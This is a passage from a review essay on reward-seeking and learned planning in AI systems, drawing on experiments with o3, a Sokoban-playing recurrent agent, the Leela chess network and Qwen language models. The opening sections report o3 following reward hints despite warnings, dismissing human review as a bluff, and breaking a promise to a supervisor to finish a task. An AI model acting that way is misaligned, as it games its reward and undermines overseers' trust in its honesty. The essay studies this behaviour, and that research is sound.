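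*A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* tests obedience more directly. The prompt asks for one kind of number but hints that a different kind will get a higher reward. Late in capabilities training, o3 followed the hint more often than it had earlier. It also followed the hint more often when the hint used words like "score" or "grade", but not when it used "cost" or "loss", so it was not simply following any instruction it found. It sometimes followed the hint even when the prompt warned that doing so would be misaligned, or that a person would review its reasoning. In some of these cases, the model dismissed the threat of review as a bluff in its reasoning.

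### Changing what a model believes about its grader

A prompt that mentions a grader may look like a test, and a model may respond to the test instead. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, avoided this by changing the model's beliefs through training. They fine-tuned one copy on invented articles and memos in which the grader prefers one behaviour and another authority, such as OpenAI's leadership, prefers the opposite. A second copy trained on documents with the preferences reversed. For a behaviour f, their measure is

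gap = R(G prefers f, D prefers not-f) − R(G prefers not-f, D prefers f)

where R is how often the model does f, G is the grader and D is the other authority. The conflict between the two is essential. If the documents described only the grader's preference, a model that tried to please users might infer that users wanted the same thing.

In the main test of honesty, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but needs the tool to finish a coding task. The table shows how often two versions of o3 broke the promise.

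| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in capabilities training | 40% | 24% | 16 |
| Late in capabilities training | 87% | 9% | 78 |

The late version nearly meets Turner's definition in this test. When the documents said that the grader rewarded honesty and the leadership wanted the task finished, it usually kept its promise and gave up the task. On harmless choices of coding style, averaged over 14 sets of tasks, the gap in the grader's favour also grew during training, while the gaps between other pairs of authorities changed much less. Højmark and colleagues then tested a version of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, that Redwood Research had trained with rewards the model could earn by tampering with tests. On one style choice in short Python tasks, its average gap was 86 points, compared with 33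 for the original model.

These results count against the view that reward will play only a minor part in what a trained model pursues. But they concern pretrained language models, which Turner had not analysed, and the trend over training comes from a single run. Most of the tasks were short, and fine-tuning on the documents may have changed more than the intended beliefs. One validation result was also doubtful, because a model trained to please users still leaned slightly toward the grader in three of four sets of tasks. Højmark and colleagues attribute this to weak training of that model.

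Some evidence also comes from inside networks. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Fable 5 internally represents environments that are easier to exploit for reward differently from harder ones, and that this difference grew over training. When Anthropic steered the model's activations against its representation of the grader, the model behaved differently and earned less reward. This shows that the representation affected behaviour, but not that the model used it to compare options.

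One transcript from the late version of o3 contains such a comparison in writing, with an option, its consequence and a score. The model considered admitting that it could not finish the task, predicted that the tests would then fail and the grader would mark it down, and decided to break its promise. But the researchers picked the transcript as an illustration, and a model's written reasoning does not always match what determines its action.

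These experiments also do not distinguish fitness-seekers from schemers, since both would do what the grader rewards during training. In the discussion of the toy environment, one participant argued that a schemer would not chase rewards so openly, because that would expose its misalignment. A researcher who had worked on the environment replied that o3 had not yet had any safety training, so it had not learned that such behaviour would work against it. A model with a hidden long-term goal could have learned the same habit of pursuing reward.

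## A planner found inside a Sokoban agent (2024 to 2025)

The experiments on o3 measured which outcomes the model favoured, but they could not show whether or how it compared its options. Researchers understand more about a small network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban. It has 1.29 million parameters and learned from reward, with no search built in. By 2025 they could explain from its weights much of how it forms a plan. The network is probably the closest known case to what Hubinger and colleagues conjectured in 2019.

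### A game with permanent mistakes

In Sokoban, a player moves around a grid of walls and floor and must push every box onto a target. The player cannot pull boxes, so a box in a corner can never be moved again, and a box against a long wall can only slide along it. The levels in these studies are usually 10 by 10 squares, including a border of wall, with four boxes and four targets. A typical reward scheme gives the agent +1 for putting a box on a target, +10 for finishing the level, and -0.1 for each step.

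Suppose one target lies at the mouth of a corridor with a box beside it, and another box and target are at the far end. Pushing the near box onto its target earns 1 immediately but blocks the corridor, so the agent can never finish the level and earn the 10 for doing so. To do well, it has to choose its first move based partly on what is at the far end. Memorizing solutions helps little because a program can generate hundreds of thousands of different levels.

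### An agent with no built-in search

*An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (Guez, Mirza and colleagues, 2019) tested whether a fairly ordinary network could learn to handle such problems. The architecture was called DRC, for Deep Repeated ConvLSTM. An LSTM is a recurrent network with gates that control what it keeps in memory. In a ConvLSTM, the memory is a set of maps, called channels, with one number for each square of the level. The network updates each square by combining the values at that square and its neighbours, using the same small grid of weights, or kernel, everywhere on the map.

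The version that later researchers studied, DRC(3,3), has three of these layers with 32 channels each. It runs all three layers three times before every move, and each run is called a tick. The top layer's output feeds back into the bottom one. The agent therefore does nine layers of computation per move, and its memory carries over to the next move, so a plan can develop over several moves. A final block of ordinary layers turns the memory into a probability for each direction and an estimate of future reward.

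Guez and colleagues trained the agent with a policy gradient method that used this estimate as its baseline. The method is model-free, so neither the training algorithm nor the network started with the rules of the game, a simulator, or a procedure for trying out moves. After a billion steps, DRC(3,3) solved 99% of new levels. ATreeC, a relative of TreeQN that also has a built-in tree, solved 57%, and an agent that imagined future states with a learned model solved 84%. But a ResNet, a deep convolutional network with no memory between moves, solved 96%, so a high score alone did not show that DRC was planning.

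Guez and colleagues therefore looked for behaviour expected of a planner. An agent trained on levels with four boxes lost only 3.5% of its performance on levels with seven. They also made trained agents stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level, which raised DRC's success rate by about 5% on medium levels, those that a simpler agent had failed ten times. The picture did not change during the pause and the agent had never trained with pauses, so the extra ticks must have improved something in its memory. An LSTM whose memory was not laid out as maps did not benefit.

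### Pausing and pacing

In the December 2023 talk *Understanding Planning in Neural Networks*, Garriga-Alonso (2023) described an attempt at the research organisation FAR AI to replicate this agent in order to test mesa-optimizers empirically. Garriga-Alonso hypothesised that the network held candidate plans and an evaluation of each.

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues reported the results in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024). They trained DRC(3,3) for two billion steps on 900,000 levels, after which it solved 99.3% of ordinary test levels and 76.6% of medium ones. Six pauses at the start increased its success rate on medium levels by 4.7%, and the benefit shrank slightly beyond 16 pauses. On levels it solved only with the pauses, the agent put its first box on a target about four steps too early when it didn't pause. The extra time apparently prevented greedy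 pushes like the one at the mouth of the corridor.

Training on reward alone also produced an agent that gave up a little reward for more computation. The agent sometimes walked in a circle without touching a box, although each step reduced its reward by 0.1. Most of these circles began in the first five steps of a level, and forcing the agent to pause for six steps eliminated about 75% of the early ones. When Taufeeque and colleagues replaced a circle with the same number of pauses, the agent then followed the same path for at least 30 steps in at least 60% of levels. They also retrained the agent with an option to stand still. As they lowered the penalty for standing still, the agent did it more, but the total number of steps it spent waiting or circling stayed about the same.

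### Three tests for a plan

An agent could do better with more time for reasons other than planning. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) counted an agent as planning only if it formed plans, evaluated them by predicting their consequences, and acted on them. They trained their own DRC(3,3) agent for 250 million steps and tested it in three stages.

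The researchers first trained two kinds of probe. For each square, one predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, and the other predicted the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Either could also predict "never". The smallest probes read only the 32 values at that square in one layer and had 160 weights, so they could hardly have computed a route themselves. As a control, the researchers trained similar probes on the picture of the level.

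"Never" is the right answer for most squares, so accuracy is misleading. Bush and colleagues used the F1 score, which is high only if a probe finds most cases of an answer and is usually right when it gives that answer. The table shows the average F1 over the five possible answers, where 1 is perfect, for probes on the middle layer and on the picture.

| Prediction | One square: network | One square: picture | 3 by 3 squares: network | 3 by 3 squares: picture |
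|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where a box will go | 0.93 | 0.25 | 0.95 | 0.52 |
| Where the agent will come from | 0.86 | 0.23 | 0.89 | 0.46 |

Adding the neighbouring squares to a probe's input helped the picture probes a lot but the network probes very little. This suggests that the network stores the plan for each square at the matching place in its memory.

In the second stage, Bush and colleagues decoded the whole map after each tick and watched plans form. Routes grew forward from boxes and backward from targets, often several at once. In one level, the first plan sent a box down a corridor, where it would have cut the agent off from another box. A few ticks later, the plan had changed to a longer route that left the corridor open. In other levels, two boxes initially had routes to the same target, and then the route for one of them changed to a different target. In 1,000 episodes with five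 pauses each, the decoded plans became steadily better predictions of the agent's later actions as the pauses went on.

They also built levels with a corridor like the one described earlier. To solve at least half of these levels, the agent needed no pauses when the corridor had length 2, two pauses at length 10, and three at length 14. One would expect this if a route had to grow back from the far end before it could affect the first push.

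The evidence that the agent evaluates plans is weaker. It comes mainly from selected examples in which the agent's plan changed from a bad route to a better one, which doesn't show that the network scored either route. In five other examples, the researchers removed a wall partway through the level to open a shorter route. The agent switched to the new route in three and kept its old plan in two, so it does not always reconsider a plan that already works.

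The third stage tested whether the plans caused the agent's behaviour. Bush and colleagues designed 25 levels with a short and a long route for the agent, and another 25 with a short and a long route for a box. Rotations and reflections expanded each set to 200 levels. The researchers then changed the agent's activations using the directions their probes had learned. They added the direction for "never" along the short route and the direction for the desired move at the start of the long route. An intervention succeeded if the agent then solved the level using the long route. As a control, they added random vectors of similar size instead.

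| Layer | Agent's path: probe vectors | Agent's path: random vectors | Box's route: probe vectors | Box's route: random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Success with random vectors varied widely between sets, so disturbing the network was sometimes enough to change the agent's path. The probe vectors were far more reliable. After a successful intervention, the decoded plan also showed the long way. The same method also let the agent solve some corridor levels that it otherwise failed without pauses.

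These were simple levels made for the purpose. Taufeeque and colleagues had tried changing a single box direction on a standard set of hard levels, using a more precise edit. The box went the chosen way in 49.3% of cases. Many of the failed edits called for pushes that would have trapped the box. When the researchers counted a success if any of the three alternative directions worked, the figure rose to 82.5%. If they forced the start of a poor plan and then stopped intervening, the network usually found and followed a better plan.

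The 2024 paper nevertheless concluded, with low confidence, that the network did not search. It counted a network as searching only if it formed several plans, predicted a value for each, and chose the plan with the highest value. The researchers found no separate value for each plan. The number of pauses the agent needed on a level also had little relation to the number of positions A* had to examine to solve it.

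### Moves stored in channels

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, returned to the same trained network and found that they could read its plans without probes. They inspected all 96 channels by hand and identified 59 as path channels. Twenty of these each represent pushing a box in one direction, ten each represent moving the agent in one direction, and 29 combine several directions. A high value at a square in a "box right" channel means that a box on that square will go right.

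To test this classification, the researchers erased what a group of channels had carried over from the previous step and let the network recompute those channels from what remained. Erasing the path channels reduced the solve rate by 57.6%. Erasing the 37 other channels reduced it by 10.5%, while erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels reduced it by 41.3%. Directly editing the box channels steered the agent successfully 86.3% of the time, slightly more often than the earlier probes had.

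Some path channels cover roughly the next ten moves and others cover later ones. This helps when two boxes have to cross the same square in different directions. The network stores the second push in a long-term channel, then moves it to a short-term one after the first push has happened.

A plan starts with kernels that read the picture and activate squares next to boxes, targets and the agent. Plan extension kernels then lengthen these fragments. If R(x) is the value of a "box right" channel at column x of some row, their effect is very roughly

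R(x) ← R(x) + a·R(x − 1) + b·R(x + 1)

where a and b are positive weights. This leaves out the gates and combines kernels that are separate in the network. The term with a extends a route forward, because a box pushed right from column x − 1 arrives at x and can continue from there. The term with b extends a route backward from a target. The weights therefore contain part of a model of the game, since they encode where a push takes a box. Other kernels turn corners by passing activation from one direction's channel to another's. They are weaker, so routes tend to go straight until something stops them.

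Walls and targets add negative values that stop a route from growing into or past them. The extension kernels can spread negative values as well as positive ones, so a route that runs into a wall can fade from the blocked end back toward its start. When short-term channels for different directions are active on the same square, they inhibit each other until the strongest dominates.

### Two routes to one target

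In one of the paper's examples, a box sits above and to the left of its target. It can go down and then right, or right and then down, and both routes are equally long.

At the second tick, the "down" and "right" channels have similar values at the box's square, and other route fragments lead into the target. Over the next few ticks, the extension kernels lengthen both routes from the box and from the target, while "down" and "right" inhibit each other at the box's square. The "down" channel reinforces itself with slightly larger weights, so by the end of the second step it has won at that square, and the agent pushes the box down first. When the researchers set the weights between the two channels to zero in a similar level, both routes stayed active.

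In a larger level, the network abandoned a branch that led to a dead end. A route growing backward from the target came to a fork. It continued straight, because the straight kernels are stronger, then turned a corner and hit a wall. The wall produced a negative value, which spread back along the route and weakened it at the fork. The other branch then took over and joined the route growing from the box. When Taufeeque and colleagues forced the values at the wall to be positive, the blocked branch survived and the plan went through the wall.

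They then tried this on 512 levels. When part of a plan was fading beside a negative value, they made that value positive. This prevented the fading in 85.1% of cases in long-term channels and 48.9% in short-term ones. The second figure may be lower partly because competition between directions also produces negative values in the short-term channels.

### Whether this is a search

The agent has most of the features that people debating inner search had suggested looking for. It represents at least two routes for the same box and rejects one, and its kernels predict where a push will take the box. Altering a route's values can change which route the agent selects and what it does. Garriga-Alonso's hypothesis was largely right about candidate plans, but the part about evaluations is harder to judge.

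The 2025 paper argues that the path channels also serve as a value function. Targets supply positive values and obstacles supply negative ones, these values spread along routes, and the network selects the strongest route. The paper therefore presents the network as proof that agents can be mesa-optimizers.

In one experiment, the researchers gave the network two partly finished routes to the same target, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each with two squares left to fill in. The network chose the longer route because its last stretch was straight and so arrived with a higher value. When the longer route had three squares left and the shorter one had two, it chose the shorter one. The network therefore seems to favour whichever route connects first and most strongly, and its path channels do not record how long a route is. Length does affect the reward, since the longer route's six extra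 pushes lower it by 0.6. In ordinary levels a shorter route usually connects first, so the two criteria mostly agree, as "door" and "red" did for the maze agent.

The network has an estimate of future reward, because training required one as a baseline. A probe that reads a whole layer can recover this estimate almost perfectly. But the estimate probably comes from counting the squares in the current plan, and nobody has shown that the network uses it to choose between routes.

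So the network compares candidate routes, but the "score" of a route is just the strength of its activation. No one has shown that the network represents its objective separately, in a form that someone could change to make the same network plan for a different goal. The closest test was a 2024 intervention that used a probe trained to predict which target would receive the next box. The intervention worked in at most 13.2% of cases, though the probe was also poor, with an F1 of 0.54.

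Whether the agent meets the 2019 definition depends on how strictly one reads "explicitly represents". The agent does select among options, since routes compete inside it. This process is closer to Wentworth's account than to a tree search, because it builds routes from parts and rules out bad parts without scoring a list of complete plans. There is good evidence that the agent searches over routes, but weaker evidence that it has a mesa-objective, because we have to infer the objective from which routes it tends to choose.

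### One architecture and one game

Taufeeque and colleagues found path channels and extension kernels in four more networks trained from different random starts, so the result does not depend on one lucky training run. Most of the networks showed clear competition between directions. In the main network, this competition developed between 10 and 19 million steps, less than 1% of the way through training, so reachability was evidently not a serious obstacle here. One likely reason is that even a crude version helps. A kernel that extends a route by one square is useful when a box is close to its target, and each further improvement lets the agent handle boxes farther away.

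The architecture probably made the planner much easier to learn. The network's memory has the same layout as the level, and its kernels connect neighbouring squares, just as a push moves a box to a neighbouring square. Because the layers repeat, the network can extend a route using the same weights each time. Nobody designed the planning algorithm, but a few suitable weights in a kernel were enough to express its basic step. In the 2019 comparison, the LSTM whose memory lacked this layout solved only 74% of levels.

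Some of the findings extend to other networks. In the ResNet that Taufeeque and colleagues trained in 2024, a probe for box directions reached an F1 of 0.845. The ResNet builds its plan from scratch in a single pass through its layers, and the plan does not improve from one move to the next. Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in a ResNet, and preliminary evidence of it in a DRC agent that plays a simplified Pac-Man. None of this work traces the algorithm through the weights the way the 2025 paper does for DRC in Sokoban.

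The algorithm has limits even in Sokoban. The network can play on larger grids when its final layers are swapped for a small replacement, but it failed on winding levels of 16 by 16 squares or more, however long it paused. Its activations faded as the routes got longer, which may explain the failures. Multiplying the weights that update the memory by 1.2 let it solve such levels up to 25 by 25, which supports this explanation. Larger increases could make its plans get stuck or change chaotically.

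Twenty-one of the network's channels have no clear meaning, and the researchers do not know how the agent decides when to switch from one box to another. Sometimes moving an obstacle or the agent by one square changes the plan for no apparent reason. The researchers also caution that other architectures, such as transformers, may learn a different algorithm. Chess networks and language models are a harder test, because most of their problems cannot be reduced to drawing a route on a map.

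## Look-ahead in chess networks and language models (2024 to 2026)

Whether a chess move is good often depends on a reply and a follow-up several turns later. A program with a tree search simulates those turns. A network that chooses its move in a single forward pass has no such procedure, but it may still use look-ahead by representing moves it could make later and using them to choose the next one. This is less than a search, which also compares alternatives. Similarly, a language model outputs one token at a time but may already represent a later one.

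### A network trained on the results of a tree search

Leela Chess Zero, or Leela, is a chess engine modeled on AlphaZero, in which a network guides a Monte Carlo tree search. To study look-ahead, researchers remove the tree search and examine the network alone. The network takes one position and assigns a probability to every legal move. It is a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million parameters that treats each of the 64 squares as a token. Its score for a move depends only on the final vectors at the square the piece leaves and the square where it lands. Even without the tree search, the network has a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess.

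Nobody built a search into this network, but its training targets came from one. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, report that their version learned by supervised training on tree searches that an earlier model had run. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, describe the target. If v(m) is the number of times the search followed move m from the current position, the network learns to output

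p(m) = v(m) / Σ v(m′)

where the sum runs over all legal moves. If a search follows move A 600 times, B 150 times and C 50 times, the targets are 0.75, 0.19 and 0.06.

So Leela's training differed from that of the Sokoban agent, which learned only from reward. Leela's training gave gradient descent a detailed target for every position, and matching it meant approximating the conclusions of a search. Look-ahead in Leela is therefore weak evidence about what reward alone would produce. But the target covers only the first move and leaves out the lines that the search explored, so the network did not copy the search step by step. Gradient descent had to produce a method for getting from the position to the answer.

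### The square of the third move

Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with one winning move and a known best line for both players. They discarded puzzles that a weaker version of Leela could solve, because simple heuristics might be enough for those, and puzzles that Leela failed, because there was no reason to expect it to represent the right line. This left about 22,500. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, Black's only reply is to take it with a pawn, and White then gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4. Jenner and colleagues count each player's turn as a move, so the rook move is the third.

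For each puzzle, the researchers altered the position slightly, for example by removing one piece. They chose alterations that strongly affected Leela's choice of move but had little effect on the weaker network's. They then ran Leela on the original position while replacing its activations at one square, in one layer, with those from the altered position. If this lowered the odds Leela gave the right move, the original activations there must have carried something the network needed.

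In early layers, the altered square mattered most because the two inputs differed only there. In late layers, the square where the first move lands mattered most because it feeds directly into the output. In the middle layers, the square where the third move lands became important. Patching it in layer 10 lowered the log odds of the right move by 1.88 on average, enough to take a probability of 50% down to 13%. Patching the most influential of the other 61 squares in each puzzle lowered them by only 0.55 on average, enough to take 50% down to 37%.

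One attention head, the twelfth in layer 12, appears to carry this information back to the first move. The head has 4,096 attention weights, one for each pair of squares. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, setting the weight that links the third move's landing square to the first move's to zero lowered the log odds by over 1.5. Setting the other 4,095 weights to zero had a much smaller effect.

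Other heads follow the way a particular piece moves. A "knight head", for instance, mostly links squares a knight's move apart. In puzzles where the third move was by a rook, knight or bishop, the researchers stopped that piece's heads from reading the square where it would land. The log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of puzzles. Blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect. The network therefore seems to use these heads to work out what a piece could do from a square it has not yet reached.

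Finally, a probe could predict the third move's landing square from the activations with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on a network with random weights. The 92% figure applies only to puzzles with a single best line that Leela finds.

The selection of puzzles also matters for the other results. In 83% of the selected puzzles, up from 47% before filtering, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually because it captures a sacrificed piece. The effects were weaker in the remaining puzzles. In *Erik Jenner on Learned Look-Ahead*, Jenner told Filan that some puzzles showed no effect, but that the effects were often large in those that did. Unlike Bush and colleagues, who worked on Sokoban, the team had no intervention that made Leela switch to a chosen alternative. Subtracting the probe's direction from the activations often made Leela play worse, but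 arbitrary changes to the activations often did too.

### Longer lines and alternative moves

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended these tests to the fifth and seventh moves, the player's third and fourth. Patching the fifth move's square affected the first move in most types of puzzle. The seventh move seems to be near the limit of the network's look-ahead. A probe for that move was not very accurate but still did better than on a random network.

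The effect depended more on the pattern of a line than on its depth. It was strong when the opponent captured the piece that had just moved and the player then moved to a different square, but weak when the player recaptured on the same square. Each pattern had a similar effect at moves one to three and at moves three to five, which suggests that the network uses the same mechanism at different points in a line. It could also mean that the network has learned to recognise certain exchanges wherever they occur. Cruz could not determine whether the behaviour was planning or sophisticated pattern matching.

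Cruz also selected 609 puzzles with two good lines, A and B, in which Leela gave each first move a probability of about one half. Patching the third move of line B often made the first move of line A more likely, and vice versa. One would expect this if the network judged each first move partly by its follow-up.

### Whether Leela compares lines

A network can represent a later move without having compared alternatives. Suppose it identifies a knight sacrifice as promising, tests whether a rook could then give mate, and plays a routine move if the rook could not. It has looked ahead along only one line, and the result decides between the sacrifice and a default move that it reached without looking ahead. The main experiments by Jenner and colleagues are compatible with both this procedure and a comparison of several lines, and they say they did not test whether the network compares lines.

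Cruz's experiment with two lines comes closer, but any policy network compares moves in its last step. It converts a score z(m) for each move into a probability:

π(m) = exp(z(m)) / Σ exp(z(m′))

If A and B are the only moves and both score 1, each has a probability of 50%. Lowering B's score to 0 raises A's probability to 73%, although A's score hasn't changed. So Cruz's result shows that something at the square of B's follow-up contributes to B's score. The last step completes a small search if the network scores each move by the consequences it predicts for that line. If the network instead scores moves by recognising familiar shapes, the last step only picks the move with the most familiar shape.

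Jenner described a more direct test to Filan, which the team tried on a few positions but did not publish. In these positions, either of two moves started a sequence that led to checkmate. When the team disrupted one of the moves, the network's evaluation of the position stayed high. When they disrupted both, it fell by more than the sum of the two separate effects. A search would behave like this, because it takes the value of the best available line, but the team tried too few positions to settle whether the network was searching.

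In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) examined how a newer Leela network processes its two most probable moves. They trained simpler components to imitate the network's layers, which let them describe each computation as a small number of active features. For each move, they found the 100 features that most affected its probability. On average, the two sets shared about 13 features, or 7% of all the features in the combined sets. When the network strongly preferred one move, this overlap fell to 1.6%. In those positions, removing a feature changed later features for the same move by 67% on average, but later features for the other move by only 2%.

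Leela therefore seems to process different moves largely in parallel. Its architecture makes this easy, because moves that land on different squares have different tokens, and each layer processes tokens in parallel. We would expect separate pathways if the network scores several candidate moves independently and compares them at the end, but their separation does not show how many moves ahead each pathway computes.

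One of Lin and colleagues' examples shows how unreliable the result can be. White could checkmate in one move by taking the h7 pawn with the queen, but the network gave this move a probability of only 28.8% and preferred a pawn capture at 35.8%. One feature marked squares that an enemy rook defended. When the researchers copied it onto h7, the probability of the mating move fell to 9.3%, so the network was using a prediction about whether Black could recapture. Yet removing a white pawn that had nothing to do with the mate raised the probability to 91.7%. A search that tried every legal move would have found the mate with or without that pawn.

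### Correct moves that the last layers discard

Sandmann and colleagues applied Leela's output stage to its activations after each layer, which shows the move the network would output if it stopped there. They found many puzzles in which an intermediate layer favours the right move but the final output is a different one, and called these forgotten puzzles. Using the same filters as Jenner and colleagues, they collected 8,648 of them, compared with 23,601 puzzles that the network solved.

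The signs of look-ahead were still there. The third move's square had an unusually large effect, the same attention head carried information back from it, and a probe could read the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles. In one position, setting the single attention weight to zero cut the right move's probability from 5.8% to 1.0%.

The last layers increasingly favoured safe moves. The right move began a line with a sacrifice in 87% of the forgotten puzzles, and the network replaced it with a quiet move in 68%. To test whether this preference caused the forgetting, the researchers changed the activations near the end of the network so that it put less weight on the opponent's threats. It then solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same change raised the share it solved from 88.6% to 92.4%.

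This is good evidence that caution causes many of the errors. But with steering, the network also solved 34.4% of the puzzles in the general set that no layer had solved before, so steering did more than uncover answers the network had already found. Puzzles often reward sacrifices, so making the network bolder would help with some of them even if look-ahead contributed nothing.

The training target did not cause these failures. When Sandmann and colleagues ran the tree search that produces the targets, it gave the right move an average of 93.1% of its visits in forgotten puzzles. They think these positions probably never came up in training, and that the network applied a preference for safety that works well in ordinary games.

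Leela also has an output that estimates the chance of winning. In 97% of forgotten puzzles, this estimate was higher after the right move than after the move Leela chose. A program that tried both moves and compared the estimates would nearly always have picked the right one. So whatever comparison Leela makes within a single pass, it is not equivalent to even this short search.

This seriously complicates predicting a network's behaviour from an algorithm found inside it. Under the 2019 formula, a mesa-optimizer does whatever scores best on its mesa-objective. In Leela, however, look-ahead is only one influence on the output, and learned preferences can outweigh it. Knowing an inner search's objective would therefore predict behaviour only to the extent that the search controls the output. A wrong answer also does not show that the network failed to compute the right one.

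### Planning for the next word but one

In language models, researchers look for a representation of a word that the model has not yet written. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) count this as latent planning only if the representation causes the model both to produce the word later (forward planning) and to write a context that leads up to it (backward planning).

Their main example is the sentence "Someone who handles financial records is". The natural ending is "an accountant", but the model has to choose between "a" and "an" before it writes the noun. A model that reads "The capital of Texas" may already represent "Austin" and go on to write it, but it would write "is" first whether or not it represented "Austin", so the second condition fails. Evidence from probes alone is also not enough to meet the definition, because a probe could predict the later outputs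 of a model that counts 0, 2, 4, 6, which requires no planning.

Hanna and Ameisen tested five sizes of Qwen-3, a family of models with downloadable weights. Cases where "an" is correct are the informative ones, because "a" is far more common.

| Parameters | When "an" is correct | Features for the coming noun |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 1.7 billion | Always predicts "a" | Seldom active |
| 4 and 8 billion | Sometimes right, more often at 8 billion | Far fewer active when the model fails than when it succeeds |
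| 14 billion | Right more than 80% of the time | Many active |

Switching off the features for words like "accountant" made the models less likely to write "an". When a model had wrongly chosen "a", multiplying those features by five made "an" much more likely, even in the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models. The effect mostly disappeared when the researchers held all other features fixed, so the noun's features act mostly through other features that promote the right article. A similar test used sentences such as "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there", which should continue "is 1". Some of the smaller models could do the subtraction but still wrote "are" before the 1.

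This is real look-ahead, but only by one word. The model does not need to compare "accountant" with another noun, because a single expected noun is enough to determine the article.

### Rhymes and longer plans

Rhyming couplets allow a longer test, because the first line determines the sound on which the second should end. *What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the best-known example, which comes from work by Lindsey and colleagues on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. After the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model represented "rabbit" before it began the second line, then wrote that his hunger was like a starving rabbit. When the researchers suppressed that representation, the line became "His hunger was a powerful habit". The middle of the line changed along with its ending, so both of Hanna and Ameisen's conditions hold. But this doesn't show that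 the model had ranked "rabbit" above "habit", because it could have come up with "habit" only after the researchers suppressed "rabbit".

Hanna and Ameisen found much less planning in Qwen-3. The larger models usually began the second line with little sign of a plan, then attended back to the end of the first line when the second was nearly over. Steering the 14-billion-parameter model toward a new rhyme at the end of the first line worked about 40% of the time, compared with its normal rhyming rate of about 60%. However, the words it wrote before the rhyme suited the new rhyme no better than the original words did. A few features did prepare short phrases, such as "in the night", but planning several tokens ahead was rare even in this model.

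Maar and colleagues reached a more positive conclusion from 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They steered a model toward a new rhyme, kept only the second line, removed its last word, and asked the same model to fill the gap. The model supplied the new rhyme more often than chance, and about as often as it supplied the original rhyme for lines written without steering. The two results may not conflict. Hanna and Ameisen left the first line and the steering in place, so their models could find the rhyme without help from the middle of the second line. Maar and colleagues removed both, which makes any help from the middle easier to detect. But most of the help may come from the last few words, since "bathed in a golden" already suggests "light", so their test does not show that a plan shaped the whole line.

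In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) asked where models store information about the rhyme. In the larger models of three families, a probe could predict the coming rhyme from the activations at the line break, before the second line began. They then replaced those activations with ones from a prompt with a different rhyme, and did the same at the last word of the first line. The table shows how often the couplet ended with the new rhyme when they replaced the activations in every layer.

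| Model | Last word replaced | Line break replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |

Of the 14 models tested, only Gemma-3-27B made substantial use of the information at the line break. Five of its attention heads carry most of that information from the last word of the line to the line break. The other models attend to the rhyming word directly while they write the next line, so the apparent plan that a probe finds at the line break is an unused copy of information from the previous line. Ma and Rui used only five pairs of prompts for the replacements, but the difference between Gemma-3-27B and the other models is very large.

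Outside poetry, the range seems to be short as well. In ordinary text, Ma and Rui's probes did no better than word frequencies at predicting the eighth token ahead. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) probed models as they wrote out their reasoning. For the next two steps, a probe's top five guesses included the correct token more than half the time, and longer foresight appeared only in tasks with a regular structure. *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning* (2026) likewise found that the signal weakened sharply with distance. These results are correlations, so they may overstate how much of this information the models use.

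Hanna and Ameisen suggest that training on text puts little pressure on models to plan backward. If a model in training predicts "a" where the text has "an", it receives a small penalty for that one token, and it then makes its next prediction from the correct "an" in the text. A model that trains on its own output has to continue from its mistake, which might create more pressure to plan.

### Comparing options from memory

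All these language-model experiments concern a single planned word or rhyme. An informal experiment directly tested whether two older models, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4-turbo, could compare options. Each option was a position and a list of digits, and the model had to name the option with the largest digit at its position. Positions are counted from zero, so (2, [3, 2, 1]) is worth 1, (0, [2, 1, 3]) is worth 2 and (1, [2, 3, 1]) is worth 3, which makes the third option the correct answer.

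Both models did best when they could write out their reasoning. When they had to answer with a single letter, GPT-4-turbo had some success if the instructions came before the list, because it could work out each option's value while reading that option. If the instructions came after the list, it had to find and compare all the values from memory over the last few tokens, and neither model could do this. GPT-4-turbo also had great difficulty working out the value of a single option from memory, so comparing the values may not have been the problem.

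This kind of search is also likely to be hard because of how transformers are built. A layer applies the same weights to every token, but only once per token, so scoring ten options at a single token would take ten copies of the scoring circuit. Leela avoids this because most of its candidate moves have their own tokens. When a language model chooses its next word, the words it might write don't have their own tokens unless they are already in the text. A model that can reason in text can write the options out first, so that one copy of the circuit can score them all.

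## What reinforcement learning adds to a pretrained language model (2024 to 2026)

A language model can search by writing out its options and comparing them in text, even if it cannot compare them within a single forward pass. Most current models go through two kinds of training that could have taught them this. They first learn to predict text, some of which people wrote while working through problems. Reinforcement learning then rewards them for answers that pass a check. A model that learned to search from predicting text has largely copied the ability from people. Learning it through reinforcement would be closer to the case Hubinger and colleagues described, in which training produces search because searching works.

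### Search in written reasoning

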